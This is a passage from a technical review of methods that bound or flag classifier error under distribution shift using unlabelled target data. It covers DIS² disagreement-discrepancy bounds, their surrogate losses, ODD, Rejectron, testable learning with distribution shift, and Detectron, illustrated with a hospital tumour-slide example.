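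Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to shifts with at least 500 target examples. It confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases when critics used the network's features and in 25.7% when they used only its final scores. The other cases were inconclusive. The test also can't confirm the assumption for a new hospital before anyone has labelled its data.

### The argument from simplicity

The assumption cannot be checked without target labels, so the case for it rests on what true labelling rules are usually like. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that true labels are not chosen to make a particular classifier fail, whereas the critic is chosen for that purpose. They also cite evidence that a linear function of a network's features can often classify shifted data accurately, even when the network's final layer does not. The true rule may then be close to a linear function of those features, and a search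 over all such functions should find a critic at least as unfavourable to the classifier as the true rule.

They sum this up in a principle. If the classifier would have low target error under every simple labelling rule that roughly fits the source labels, it is more likely that its target error is low than that the true rule is complicated.

An example with points on a plane shows how DIS² differs from the classical bound. The target points lie apart from the source points, so the HΔH divergence is at its maximum and the classical bound is vacuous for every linear classifier. For one classifier, the best linear critic has a discrepancy of only about 50%. That classifier could still be wrong on every target point, but only if the true boundary between the classes bent sharply. A second classifier also fits the source data, but it could be wrong on every target point even if the true boundary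 were straight, so DIS² correctly gives a bound of 100%.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on which information the network's features preserve. Suppose the network gives darkly stained normal patches at the new hospital the same features as tumour patches at the original hospitals. A critic that agrees with the classifier on the source tumours must then also agree with it on the dark normal patches, so it can't reveal the classifier's mistakes there. The true rule may be simple to a pathologist looking at the slide even if no function of the network's features can express it.

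### Training the critic

The critic is a linear classifier that scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. On source inputs, it is trained to match the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, so it also learns to copy the classifier's mistakes. The loss on these inputs is the standard cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's prediction.

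On target inputs, the training uses a *disagreement loss*. Let s be the critic's score for the class that the classifier predicted, and r the average of its scores for the other classes:

disagreement loss = ln(1 + exp(s − r)) / ln(2)

When r is 0, the loss is 5.8 if s is 4 and 0.03 if s is −4. Whenever the critic agrees with the classifier, s is the highest score, so s − r is at least 0 and the loss is at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least the fraction of target inputs on which the two agree, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on that fraction. With two classes, this loss is the ordinary one for predicting the opposite class.

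Training minimises the average source loss plus the average target loss. Rosenfeld and Garg drop the constant that scales each loss, because this often leads to a larger discrepancy. Training with a poor loss produces a weak critic and a bound that is too low. Marchant and colleagues later showed that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss also has a flaw.

To be cautious, Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several random starts and with several settings, then keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. They don't have to divide δ by the number of critics, because picking the largest discrepancy can only raise the bound. If the assumption holds for any one critic, this bound is at least as safe as that critic's bound.

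### Features or logits

The critic can use either the network's features, which are the outputs of its second-to-last layer, or its *logits*, which are its final class scores. A network may have hundreds of features but only ten logits in a ten-class task. The logits are a linear function of the features, so any linear critic on the logits can also be written as a linear critic on the features. The best critic on the features therefore has at least as large a discrepancy, which makes the bound more likely to hold but looser.

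Rosenfeld and Garg use the logits for their main results. They argue that the features of a trained network vary mostly in a few directions, often not many more than the number of classes, so the logits should keep most of the relevant information. They also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. This also tightened the bound, but with too few directions the bound failed on many shifts.

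Training can help show when the critic has become too restricted. A critic with enough features quickly learns to agree with the classifier on source data, while a restricted one learns slowly and unevenly. The *validity score* divides the critic's highest source agreement by the total change in agreement up to that point, starting from zero and counting both rises and falls. If agreement goes from 60% to 80% to 95%, the score is 1. If it goes from 60% to 50%, 90%, 70% and then 95%, the score is 0.95/1.55, or about 0.61.

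Keeping only bounds with a score above 0.9 gave a mean absolute error of about 13 points and coverage of 88%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 reduced the error to 10 points and the coverage to 73%. A developer can thus accept some loss of coverage for a lower error, but the score is only roughly related to how loose a bound is and doesn't guarantee that a particular bound holds.

### Results on eleven datasets

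Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound with δ = 0.01 on 11 image datasets, including the tumour patches and satellite images. The assumption is less plausible for classifiers trained adversarially to make source and target features look alike, and the table leaves these out. The last column gives the average amount by which a method underestimated the error, counting only the cases where it did.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage | Average underestimate (points) |
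|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 12.2 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.5 |
| DIS², features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| DIS², logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| DIS², logits, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

The coverage percentages correspond to 90 cases, so the bound on logits failed once, by about a tenth of a point. One failure in 90 is close to what δ = 0.01 allows. However, the cases are not independent, because they combine a smaller number of shifts with several training methods.

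On average, ATC's estimates were less than half as far from the true error as the DIS² bound, which was almost always too high. But ATC's estimates were too low in 70% of cases, and the gap tended to grow as the true error rose. If the true error at a hospital were 20%, a DIS² bound that missed by the average amount would be about 35%, which could lead the hospital to reject a usable classifier. An average underestimate by ATC would put the error at about 12%.

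Much of the bound's looseness comes from the allowance for sampling. Without it, the mean absolute error falls to 8.3 points, close to ATC's. But the result is then no longer a bound, and it underestimated the classifier's error in about a quarter of cases. More held-out data would shrink the allowance and keep the guarantee. The rest of the looseness comes from the critic, which finds a labelling that gives the classifier a higher error than the real labels do.

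A simpler way to get cautious estimates is to add a fixed margin to ATC or COT. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the margin using ten of the datasets and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. The table shows the results for two intended coverage levels.

| Method | Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Mean absolute error (points) | Average underestimate (points) |
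|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC plus margin | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| COT plus margin | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| ATC plus margin | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 | 12.7 |
| COT plus margin | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 | 4.8 |

At the 95% level, both alternatives come close to DIS², and COT has a slightly lower mean absolute error. Rosenfeld and Garg's claim that these adjustments make the other methods less accurate than theirs is therefore true only at the higher level. The stronger argument for the critic is that when the alternatives failed, they still underestimated the error by several points. Choosing their margins also requires labelled data from other shifts, and the shift at a new hospital may not resemble any of them.

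## When does the critic's bound fail?

The DIS² bound fails when the true labels imply a larger rise in error than the critic does, by more than the sampling term allows for. There are two possible causes. Either no critic in the chosen set is pessimistic enough, or one exists and training doesn't find it. Writing Δ for the disagreement discrepancy and f for the classifier, the shortfall has two parts:

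Δ(f, true labels) − Δ(f, trained critic) = [Δ(f, true labels) − Δ(f, best critic)] + [Δ(f, best critic) − Δ(f, trained critic)]

The second bracket is never negative, because no critic in the set has a larger discrepancy than the best one. The first bracket is usually negative, because the best critic's discrepancy tends to exceed the true rise in error, so the bound can hold even if training finds a somewhat worse critic. For example, if the true rise is 23 points and the best critic has a discrepancy of 40, a critic with a discrepancy of 30 still gives a valid bound.

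### Domain-adversarial training

Developers can use unlabelled target data to improve a classifier as well as to evaluate it. In *domain-adversarial training*, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell source inputs from target inputs by their features, while the classifier learns features that make this as hard as possible.

Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this training hides the difference the critic needs. Any critic can serve as a discriminator: guess "target" where it disagrees with the classifier and "source" where it agrees. On equal numbers of source and target inputs, the accuracy of these guesses is:

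½ × (1 − source disagreement) + ½ × (target disagreement) = (1 + discrepancy) / 2

The critic's bound can fail when training makes source and target features hard to tell apart, because matching the features does not guarantee that the labels match. If a critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of source patches and 35% of target patches, its disagreements can be used to identify the origin of 65% of patches in an even mix. If no discriminator can do better than 55% using the trained features, no critic that uses those features can have a discrepancy above 10 points. A classifier with a source error of 7% would then get a bound of at most 17% plus the sampling term, even if its target error were 60%.

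The argument holds only if the discriminator used in training can represent the rule "the critic and the classifier disagree". In practice the matching is also incomplete, so some critics can still find a difference. The table gives Rosenfeld and Garg's results for classifiers trained with two domain-adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage | Average underestimate (points) |
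|---|---|---|---|
| Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) | 8.4 | 18.3% | 10.0 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 8.1 | 18.3% | 9.7 |
| DIS², features | 19.2 | 100% | none |
| DIS², logits | 9.4 | 75.0% | 5.3 |
| DIS², logits, without the sampling term | 6.4 | 41.7% | 8.9 |

On logits, the bound's coverage was 75%, compared with 98.9% for other classifiers. It failed in 15 of 60 cases, whereas δ = 0.01 would allow about one failure. When it failed, it was too low by 5.3 points on average, about half as much as ATC and COT.

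The bound on features held in every case but was about twice as far from the true error. The features presumably retain more of the differences that adversarial training failed to remove. Developers know how they trained their own classifiers, so they can anticipate this failure and use the features, but a hospital that buys a classifier might have to ask how it was trained.

### Why perfect training can miss the best critic

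The discrepancy counts agreements and disagreements, so it changes in jumps and gradient descent cannot maximise it directly. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, or *surrogate*. A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if minimising it also maximises the discrepancy for any source and target distributions. The definition assumes unlimited data and allows any critic, however complicated.

Marchant and colleagues proved that the earlier surrogates used in DIS² and Detectron lack this property when there are more than two classes. Detectron is Ginsberg and colleagues' test for harmful shifts. Both surrogates use cross-entropy to encourage agreement on source data, but their disagreement losses on target data differ.

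The proof works one input at a time because an unrestricted critic can choose its answer at each input separately. Let r be the input's frequency on the source distribution divided by its frequency on the target distribution. Disagreeing with the classifier at that input raises target disagreement in proportion to the input's target frequency and source disagreement in proportion to its source frequency. The critic with the largest discrepancy therefore disagrees wherever r is below 1 and agrees wherever r is above 1.

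A critic trained on a surrogate instead chooses its class probabilities to minimise:

r × (−ln q) + disagreement loss

where q is the probability it gives to the classifier's predicted class. Both earlier disagreement losses are lowest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally. The classifier's class can then come first with a small share. Suppose there are ten classes and r is 0.6. The critic that minimises the DIS² surrogate gives 11.2% to the classifier's class and 9.9% to each of the other nine. It has learned to put nearly 89% of its probability on disagreeing, but its top class is still the classifier's, so it counts as agreeing.

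With K classes, the mismatch occurs when r is between K/(2K − 2) and 1 for DIS², and between 1/(K − 1) and 1 for Detectron.

| Number of classes | Lower limit, DIS² loss | Lower limit, Detectron loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no mismatch) | 1 (no mismatch) |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

For each group of inputs in this region, the critic misses an amount of discrepancy equal to the difference between the group's target share and its source share. If inputs with r = 0.6 made up 50% of the target data and 30% of the source data, the trained critic would miss 20 points of discrepancy, and more data would not help. The limits in the table are for the DIS² loss without its constant of 1/ln 2. Including it would raise the limit for ten classes to about 0.80, which would shrink the region but not remove it.

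The result doesn't affect two-class tasks such as tumour detection, where the three losses (the two earlier ones and the replacement below) are the same apart from constants. It also has no effect if source and target don't overlap, because r is then either zero or infinite. It applies to unrestricted critics, whereas the critics in DIS² are linear and can't set their outputs independently at each input. The theory therefore shows that the earlier losses can fail, but not how much they worsen a real critic.

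### The replacement loss

Marchant and colleagues propose a disagreement loss that depends only on q:

disagreement loss = −ln(1 − q)

The total loss at each input is now lowest when q = r/(1 + r), which is below 50% exactly when r is below 1. The loss does not constrain how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Marchant and colleagues present a proof that this surrogate is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

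The proof assumes that the most probable class must have a probability above 50%, which is true only with two classes. With ten classes and r = 0.6, the best value of q, the probability the critic gives to the classifier's predicted class, is 37.5%. The critic disagrees with the classifier if it puts the remaining 62.5% on a single class, but it still agrees if it spreads that 62.5% evenly over the other nine, at 6.9% each. The loss is the same in both cases, so a perfectly trained critic can still miss the largest discrepancy. Unlike the old losses, though, this one has a critic that achieves the largest discrepancy among its optimal solutions.

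The gap would close if the critic predicted its highest-scoring class other than the classifier's wherever q is below 50%. It would then disagree with the classifier exactly where r is below 1. The DIS² theorem applies to any critic fixed before the final measurement, so the rest of the method would not change.

Rosenfeld and Garg had already tested this loss in a different notation, crediting it to Pagliardini and colleagues. They found that it gave very high discrepancies on some shifts, but a slightly lower average discrepancy than their own loss (p = 0.009 on held-out data).

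### Tests of the replacement loss

Marchant and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They repeated the DIS² experiments with the original code, using critics on logits, and the replacement loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. No critic's discrepancy can exceed the true maximum, so the larger value is always the better estimate of it. It is unclear why the two papers disagree, but a developer can train critics with both losses and keep the largest discrepancy.

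The new loss also reduced the number of times the bound failed on domain-adversarial classifiers, from 13 to 6. Both sets of critics used the same logits, so in at least seven of the 13 failures a sufficiently pessimistic critic existed, but training with the original loss did not find it. Hidden differences in the features could explain only the other failures.

For small values of δ, the bound failed more often than δ allows with both losses, though less often with the replacement for most values. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported failure rates at or below δ, but their figure left out domain-adversarial classifiers, which the newer comparison appears to include. Choosing a smaller δ gives little protection, because δ accounts only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. With 5,000 examples from each distribution, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the bound by only 2 percentage points,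 which isn't enough to make up for a critic whose discrepancy is 10 percentage points too low.

Marchant and colleagues also tested the bound on target data designed to make it fail. They altered up to half of the target images, changing each colour value by at most 4/255, so that the classifier made more mistakes while the critic kept agreeing with it. The replacement loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered and in all cases when half were. The bound also failed least often with this loss at every share of altered images, but it failed more often with all three losses as that share grew.

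The table shows three of the CIFAR-10 shifts, with all figures in percent. Marchant and colleagues caution against reading much into individual shifts, because they ran each attack only once.

| Target images | Share altered | True error | Bound, replacement loss | Bound, DIS² loss | Bound, Detectron loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test set | 0 | 9.3 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| New test set | 50 | 35.7 | 28.5 | 20.2 | 15.4 |
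| Frost | 0 | 16.9 | 56.7 | 26.5 | 16.9 |
| Frost | 50 | 35.7 | 51.9 | 27.0 | 14.5 |
| Altered saturation | 0 | 8.8 | 37.6 | 15.4 | 12.6 |
| Altered saturation | 50 | 29.0 | 31.6 | 14.3 | 11.8 |

When half the images had been tampered with, the bound from the replacement loss held on two of the three shifts, while the bounds from the other two losses failed on all three. Without tampering, the original DIS² loss already gave valid bounds, 9 to 30 points lower than those from the replacement loss. On CIFAR-100 images with altered contrast, the replacement loss gave a vacuous bound of 100% for a classifier with an error of 33%, though the original loss did little better at 94%. Marchant and colleagues suggest that better estimates of the discrepancy could lead to tighter bounds. But a larger discrepancy always gives a looser bound, so the replacement loss makes the bound more trustworthy but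 less informative.

This drawback doesn't arise in the same way in shift detection, because the test compares the critic's disagreement on target data with its normal level on source data. Marchant and colleagues put their loss into Detectron and tried it on heart-disease records with five levels of severity, using decision trees as critics. They measured the *AUC*, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a shifted sample than to an unshifted one.

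| Target patients | AUC, Detectron loss | AUC, replacement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The improvement is clear for small samples, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap at any size. However, the result comes from a single dataset, and the comparison is with the loss that has the wider region of mismatch. With only two levels, sick and healthy, the losses would have been equivalent.

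### Where source and target overlap

The replacement loss makes critics more pessimistic, but Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy) that DIS² critics are often more pessimistic than they need to be. They too focus on inputs that occur in both distributions. On these inputs, the source half of the training objective favours agreement with the classifier and the target half favours disagreement. If an input is equally common in both distributions, agreeing and disagreeing give the same discrepancy, so the objective doesn't determine which the critic learns. The critic may therefore disagree with the classifier even on familiar inputs, where the classifier is probably right.

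Mishra and Liu define the overlap as the set of inputs whose probability density exceeds some threshold in both distributions. The change in the classifier's error then splits into two parts:

target error = source error + (rise from inputs in the overlap) + (rise from inputs outside it)

They assume that the first rise is zero or negative, because the classifier learned from plenty of similar examples. They also assume that the second is at most the discrepancy between the classifier and the trained critic outside the overlap. This gives a new bound:

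target error ≤ (measured source error) + (measured discrepancy outside the overlap) + (the same sampling term as in DIS²)

The first assumption can fail even when the classifier is equally reliable on overlapping inputs in the source and target data, because it compares how much these inputs add to the overall error, not the error rates on them. Suppose that the classifier is wrong on 5% of overlapping inputs at every hospital, and that these inputs make up 20% of the source data but 60% of the target data. They then add 1 percentage point to the source error and 3 to the target error, so the assumption fails by 2 points.

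Before training the critic, Mishra and Liu train a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They multiply the critic's disagreement loss on each target input by the domain classifier's probability that the input came from the target distribution. A target patch that looks unlike any source patch keeps nearly its full weight, while one that could equally have come from either distribution gets half. They leave the source loss at full weight so that the critic still learns to agree with the classifier where the two distributions overlap.

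We can calculate how much disagreement this gives up for two classes and a perfect domain classifier. With equal amounts of source and target data, the weight is 1/(1 + r), so an unrestricted critic disagrees only where r < 1/(1 + r), or r below about 0.62. A critic with the largest discrepancy would also disagree where r is between 0.62 and 1. The method therefore creates, by design, the kind of mismatch that the replacement loss is meant to remove, and its bound depends on the true labels being mild in that region.

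On 4,000 artificial datasets of points on a plane, DIS² critics disagreed with the classifier more on source data as the overlap between source and target data grew, while ODD critics did not. The ODD bounds were tighter because training produced a different critic. For any given critic, leaving the overlap out of the calculation hardly changed the discrepancy.

Mishra and Liu then reran the DIS² experiments on image datasets and added a set of online comments, with δ = 0.01.

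| Classifiers and critic inputs | Mean absolute error, DIS² (points) | Mean absolute error, ODD (points) | Coverage, DIS² | Coverage, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, logits | 15.3 | 11.9 | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary, features | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Domain-adversarial, logits | 8.8 | 7.4 | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| Domain-adversarial, features | 18.9 | 16.6 | 100% | 93.3% |

For ordinary classifiers on logits, ODD brought the bound 3.4 points closer to the true error, but failures rose from one to six in 91 cases, well above the 1% that δ allows. It is therefore safer to treat the result as a cautious estimate than as a bound. The failures were small, averaging 2.9 points. ODD also trades caution for accuracy better than dropping the sampling term from DIS², which gave a mean absolute error of 10.0 points but coverage of only 68.1%.

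Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD fails when the domain classifier overestimates the overlap. Its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and they depend on how long it trains and which features it uses. Domain-adversarial classifiers are especially risky because they are trained to make source and target features overlap. The domain classifier then estimates a large overlap even if the features have lost the information needed to label target inputs correctly. When ODD failed on the logits of these classifiers, its bound was too low by 7.4 points on average, compared with 5.0 for DIS². Its coverage on features was no longer complete either, so the original DIS² bound on features remains the safer choice for a domain-adversarial classifier.

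## Can unlabelled data show when a model should not be relied on?

A hospital may only need to know which patches to leave to a pathologist, or whether to use a classifier at all, rather than the classifier's error rate. Rejectron rejects individual inputs, testable learning with distribution shift rejects a whole target sample, and Detectron raises an alarm. Like the critic's error bound, these methods mostly look for inputs on which classifiers disagree despite agreeing on source data. Their warnings are often useful, but the absence of a warning is evidence of low error only under an assumption about the true labels.

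### Rejecting individual inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced Rejectron for two-class tasks. It takes n labelled source examples, n unlabelled target inputs and a tolerance ε, such as 5%:

1. From a fixed set of candidates, choose the classifier h that makes the fewest mistakes on the source examples. Start by accepting every input.
2. Find the candidate c with the highest score. The score is the fraction of target inputs that are still accepted and on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the fraction of source examples on which c disagrees with h.
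3. If the score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.

A single disagreement with h on the source data lowers c's score by (n + 1)/n, more than c could gain by disagreeing on every target input. The chosen candidates therefore agree with h on all the source examples.

Suppose the only feature is nucleus size, and each candidate labels a patch "tumour" if the size is above some cutoff. In the source data, normal patches have sizes up to 4 and tumour patches have sizes above 6, and h has a cutoff of 5. Of 1,000 target patches, 200 have sizes between 5 and 6, and 100 have sizes between 4 and 5. A cutoff of 6 fits the source data equally well but changes the label of 20% of target patches, so Rejectron rejects sizes between 5 and 6. In the next round, it uses a cutoff of 4 and rejects sizes between 4 and 5. It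 then stops, because every cutoff that fits the source data gives the other 700 patches the same labels.

Ordinary training software can do the search in step 2. The developer gives it n + 1 copies of each source example with h's label, and one copy of each accepted target input with the opposite of h's label. The candidate with the fewest mistakes on this artificial dataset has the highest score. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. With 50,000 source examples, the artificial dataset would have about 2.5 billion entries. The method also requires an exact search for the candidate with the fewest mistakes, which is often intractable.

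### What Rejectron guarantees

The guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the candidates and is the same for source and target inputs. Let v be the VC dimension of the candidate set, and set the tolerance to:

ε = √( 8v × ln(2n) / n ) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these hold:

fraction of target inputs that Rejectron accepts and mislabels ≤ 2ε

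fraction of source inputs that Rejectron rejects ≤ ε

The limit on mistakes follows from the same idea as the critic's bound. The true rule is a candidate, and it agrees with h on all the source examples because h makes no mistakes there. If the accepted inputs that h mislabels made up more than a fraction ε of the target sample, the true rule would score above ε and the search would continue. The factor of 2 allows for new target inputs. The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron rejects none of the source examples it was given, so it is unlikely to reject many new ones from the same distribution.

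The limits are loose unless the samples are very large. For linear classifiers on nine features (v = 10), with 100,000 examples from each distribution and δ = 0.01, at most 9.9% of source inputs are rejected and at most 19.9% of target inputs are accepted but misclassified. With 10 million examples, the limits fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. With 999 features, even 300,000 examples give a vacuous limit on accepted mistakes. A better algorithm could not improve much on this in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some candidate sets the expected sum of the two fractions is at least a constant times √(v/n), even with unlimited unlabelled data.

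The first fraction is also a share of all target inputs, including rejected ones, so the error rate among accepted inputs can be higher. If Rejectron accepts 10% of target patches and the first fraction is 5%, half of the labels it gives are wrong. There is also no general limit on how many target inputs it rejects. If a new stain makes every patch distinguishable from the source patches, Rejectron may reject them all. But the guarantee does limit how many familiar inputs it rejects. Rejected patches of kinds that are at most twice as common at the new hospital as in the source data make up at most 2ε of all target inputs.

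The most important assumption is that the true rule is one of the candidates. In the cell-size example, suppose that inflammation at the new hospital gives some normal cells nuclei of size 9. Then no cutoff can describe the true rule, and Rejectron would accept these patches and call them tumours. A weaker assumption is that some candidate has an error of at most η on both distributions, but then no method can guarantee that the rate of mistakes on the target and the rate of rejections on the source are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this is 3.5%.

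### Why the target inputs are needed

A classifier can also decline to label some inputs using a rule based only on source data, such as rejecting inputs when its confidence is low. But someone who finds one image that fools the classifier can send thousands of near-copies, and this sudden cluster of similar inputs would be visible only in the target data.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. Half of the test images were ordinary, and the other half were 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified image for each letter. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from source data when to abstain, rejected 24.0% of this test set, hardly more than the 21.1% of ordinary letters it rejected. A classifier trained to tell source images from target images could separate out most of the copies.

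That method is a simplified, one-round version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that needs no source labels. URejectron searches for pairs of candidates that agree on source inputs and disagree on target inputs. It can therefore reject inputs that h labels correctly, even if every well-fitting alternative to h would give them the same label. The experiment supports using target data but does not test the full algorithm. On a second test set, where half of the letters were capitals, SelectiveNet's error was only 0.81% on the letters it accepted, so an ordinary method may be enough when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

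### Rejecting a whole sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for guarantees that don't require an intractable search. In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects the target sample or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions:

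- *Soundness*: the probability that it accepts and outputs a classifier with a target error above ε is at most δ.
- *Completeness*: if source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects. But it doesn't require the algorithm to accept after a harmless shift, so one that rejected data from every hospital with a slightly different stain would still qualify. Acceptance certifies only the classifier the algorithm itself produces, so a hospital can't use the algorithm directly to check a classifier it has bought.

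The soundness condition above assumes that one candidate labels both distributions perfectly. If none does, the certified error rises to a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any candidate achieves, as in the classical bound of Ben-David and colleagues. In one general theorem, the certified error is 32λ + ε, which is vacuous if λ is above about 3%. Nobody can measure λ without target labels.

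Some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Suppose the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, but every label is reversed. The algorithm receives the same data as it would if nothing had changed, so it has to accept, and its classifier is wrong on nearly every target input. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since λ is 100% here.

### An algorithm for halfspaces

A *halfspace* is a linear classifier for two classes. It is *origin-centred* if it predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights with length 1. Suppose that the source inputs have d features and follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. Klivans and colleagues give this algorithm:

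1. Set β = ε^(3/2) / (10√d).
2. Find the weight vector ŵ that makes the fewest mistakes on the source data. Use enough examples to ensure that the true vector is very likely to be within a distance β of ŵ. The number required grows roughly as (d/ε)^(3/2).
3. For each target input, check whether any two weight vectors within β of ŵ would give it different labels. This only takes the highest and lowest values of w·x among those vectors.
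4. Reject the sample if the labels can differ for more than 3ε/4 of the target inputs. Otherwise, accept it and output the classifier with weights ŵ.

With 100 features and ε = 10%, β is about 0.0003. Only inputs within about 0.02 degrees of the decision boundary, measured from the origin, can receive different labels. About 0.25% of source inputs are that close, so a target sample from the same distribution would fall well within the 7.5% limit. If a sample is within the limit, the true rule and the output can disagree on at most 7.5% of it, and the remaining 2.5 points of ε allow for sampling error.

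The target distribution can be anything. Even if all its inputs were a thousand times larger than the source inputs, the algorithm would accept them as long as few were near the boundary. This is possible because Gaussian source data vary in every direction and so determine every weight. If all source patches had the same stain, they would contain no information about the weight on stain colour, and a cautious algorithm would have to reject data from a hospital with darker slides.

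The method does not work for halfspaces with an arbitrary cutoff. If the cutoff is so high that all source examples have the same label, the data hardly constrain the weights, and the region of possible disagreement is large. In that case, the algorithm checks that the target inputs are not unusually spread out in any direction before predicting the common label everywhere. The check uses *moment matching*, which compares averages of products of features with the values expected under the Gaussian distribution.

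Moment matching also works for richer classifiers. The algorithm fits a polynomial to the source labels and accepts the target data if its moments nearly match those of the source data. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so when the moments match, its average is nearly the same on both distributions. If the true rule lies between two polynomials that are close on source data, those two polynomials are also close on target data, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate there.

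The table shows how the running time grows. Õ hides logarithmic factors.

| True rule | Source inputs | Perfect candidate required? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin-centred halfspace | Gaussian and similar bell-shaped distributions | No | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian | Yes | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Any halfspace | Gaussian, or uniform on binary features | No | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
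| Decision tree with s nodes | Uniform on binary features | No | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

With 100 features and ε = 10%, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third gives 10²⁰⁰, ignoring constants. Allowing for imperfect labels can therefore make an algorithm unusable.

### Hardness results

Some rules are learnable in the ordinary sense but much harder to certify after a shift. One example is *monotone* rules on binary features, where switching a feature on never changes the label from positive to negative. Klivans and colleagues prove that with ε and δ of at most 0.1, TDS learning of these rules takes at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when the number of features, d, is large, regardless of computing power. At 1,000 features, the formula gives about a trillion examples. The same bound applies to rules that label the inside of a convex region positive.

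For halfspaces, the difficulty depends on the source distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if an algorithm has to work for every source distribution, rejecting whole samples is about as hard as rejecting individual inputs with guarantees like Rejectron's. This is surprising because one decision about a whole sample seems to contain much less information than separate decisions about each input.

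The proof turns a TDS algorithm into one that rejects individual inputs. If the TDS algorithm accepts source samples more often than target samples, then replacing the inputs in a source sample with target inputs, one at a time, must lower the probability of acceptance at some step. The algorithm's decision at that step is therefore a weak test of whether a single input came from the source or the target. Combining many of these tests divides the inputs into regions. The new algorithm uses the TDS classifier in regions where the TDS algorithm accepts, and rejects inputs in regions that contain almost only target data. It can assign any label in regions that contain almost only source data, because they contribute little to target error.

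An efficient TDS algorithm for halfspaces with arbitrary source distributions would therefore also solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". Most researchers would not expect such an algorithm to exist. Assumptions like the Gaussian one thus seem necessary, but features from real images may not satisfy them.

Asking for more labels can remove the difficulty. Klivans, Patel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for halfspaces that works with any source and target distributions if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the target data. For tissue slides, these inputs might be artificial images that a pathologist would struggle to label.

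### Other extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends TDS learning to regression, where the labels are numbers. One of its algorithms learns networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units in polynomial time, provided the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition that limits extreme values. This is the closest the theory comes to the neural networks used in practice, which usually have many more layers.

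Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, tightens the certificate for cases where no candidate is perfect. For a classifier h, define:

shift multiaccuracy error = largest value of (target disagreement of h and f − source error of f) over all candidates f

A developer can estimate this without target labels. Now let f be the candidate whose source and target errors add up to λ. By the triangle inequality, h's target error is at most its target disagreement with f plus f's target error. Subtracting and adding f's source error gives:

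target error of h ≤ shift multiaccuracy error + λ

An algorithm that accepts only when the first term is at most ε therefore certifies an error of at most λ + ε. The usual definition adds the lowest source error of any candidate to this bound. If there is no shift and the best candidate has an error of 5%, λ is 10%, so the new bound is 10% + ε and the usual one is 15% + ε.

The stricter definition takes more computation to satisfy. Stavropoulos proves that, for halfspaces and Gaussian source inputs, the running time must grow at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. The result covers algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, such as gradient descent. The certificate also still contains the unknown λ.

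### Raising an alarm

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron's search to neural networks and decision trees with any number of classes. Their test, Detectron, gives up the guarantee on errors and asks whether disagreeing is easier on target data than on source data. It trains *constrained disagreement classifiers*, which learn the source labels as the original classifier did but also try to contradict it on a small sample:

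1. Train a constrained disagreement classifier on the labelled source data and the unlabelled target sample.
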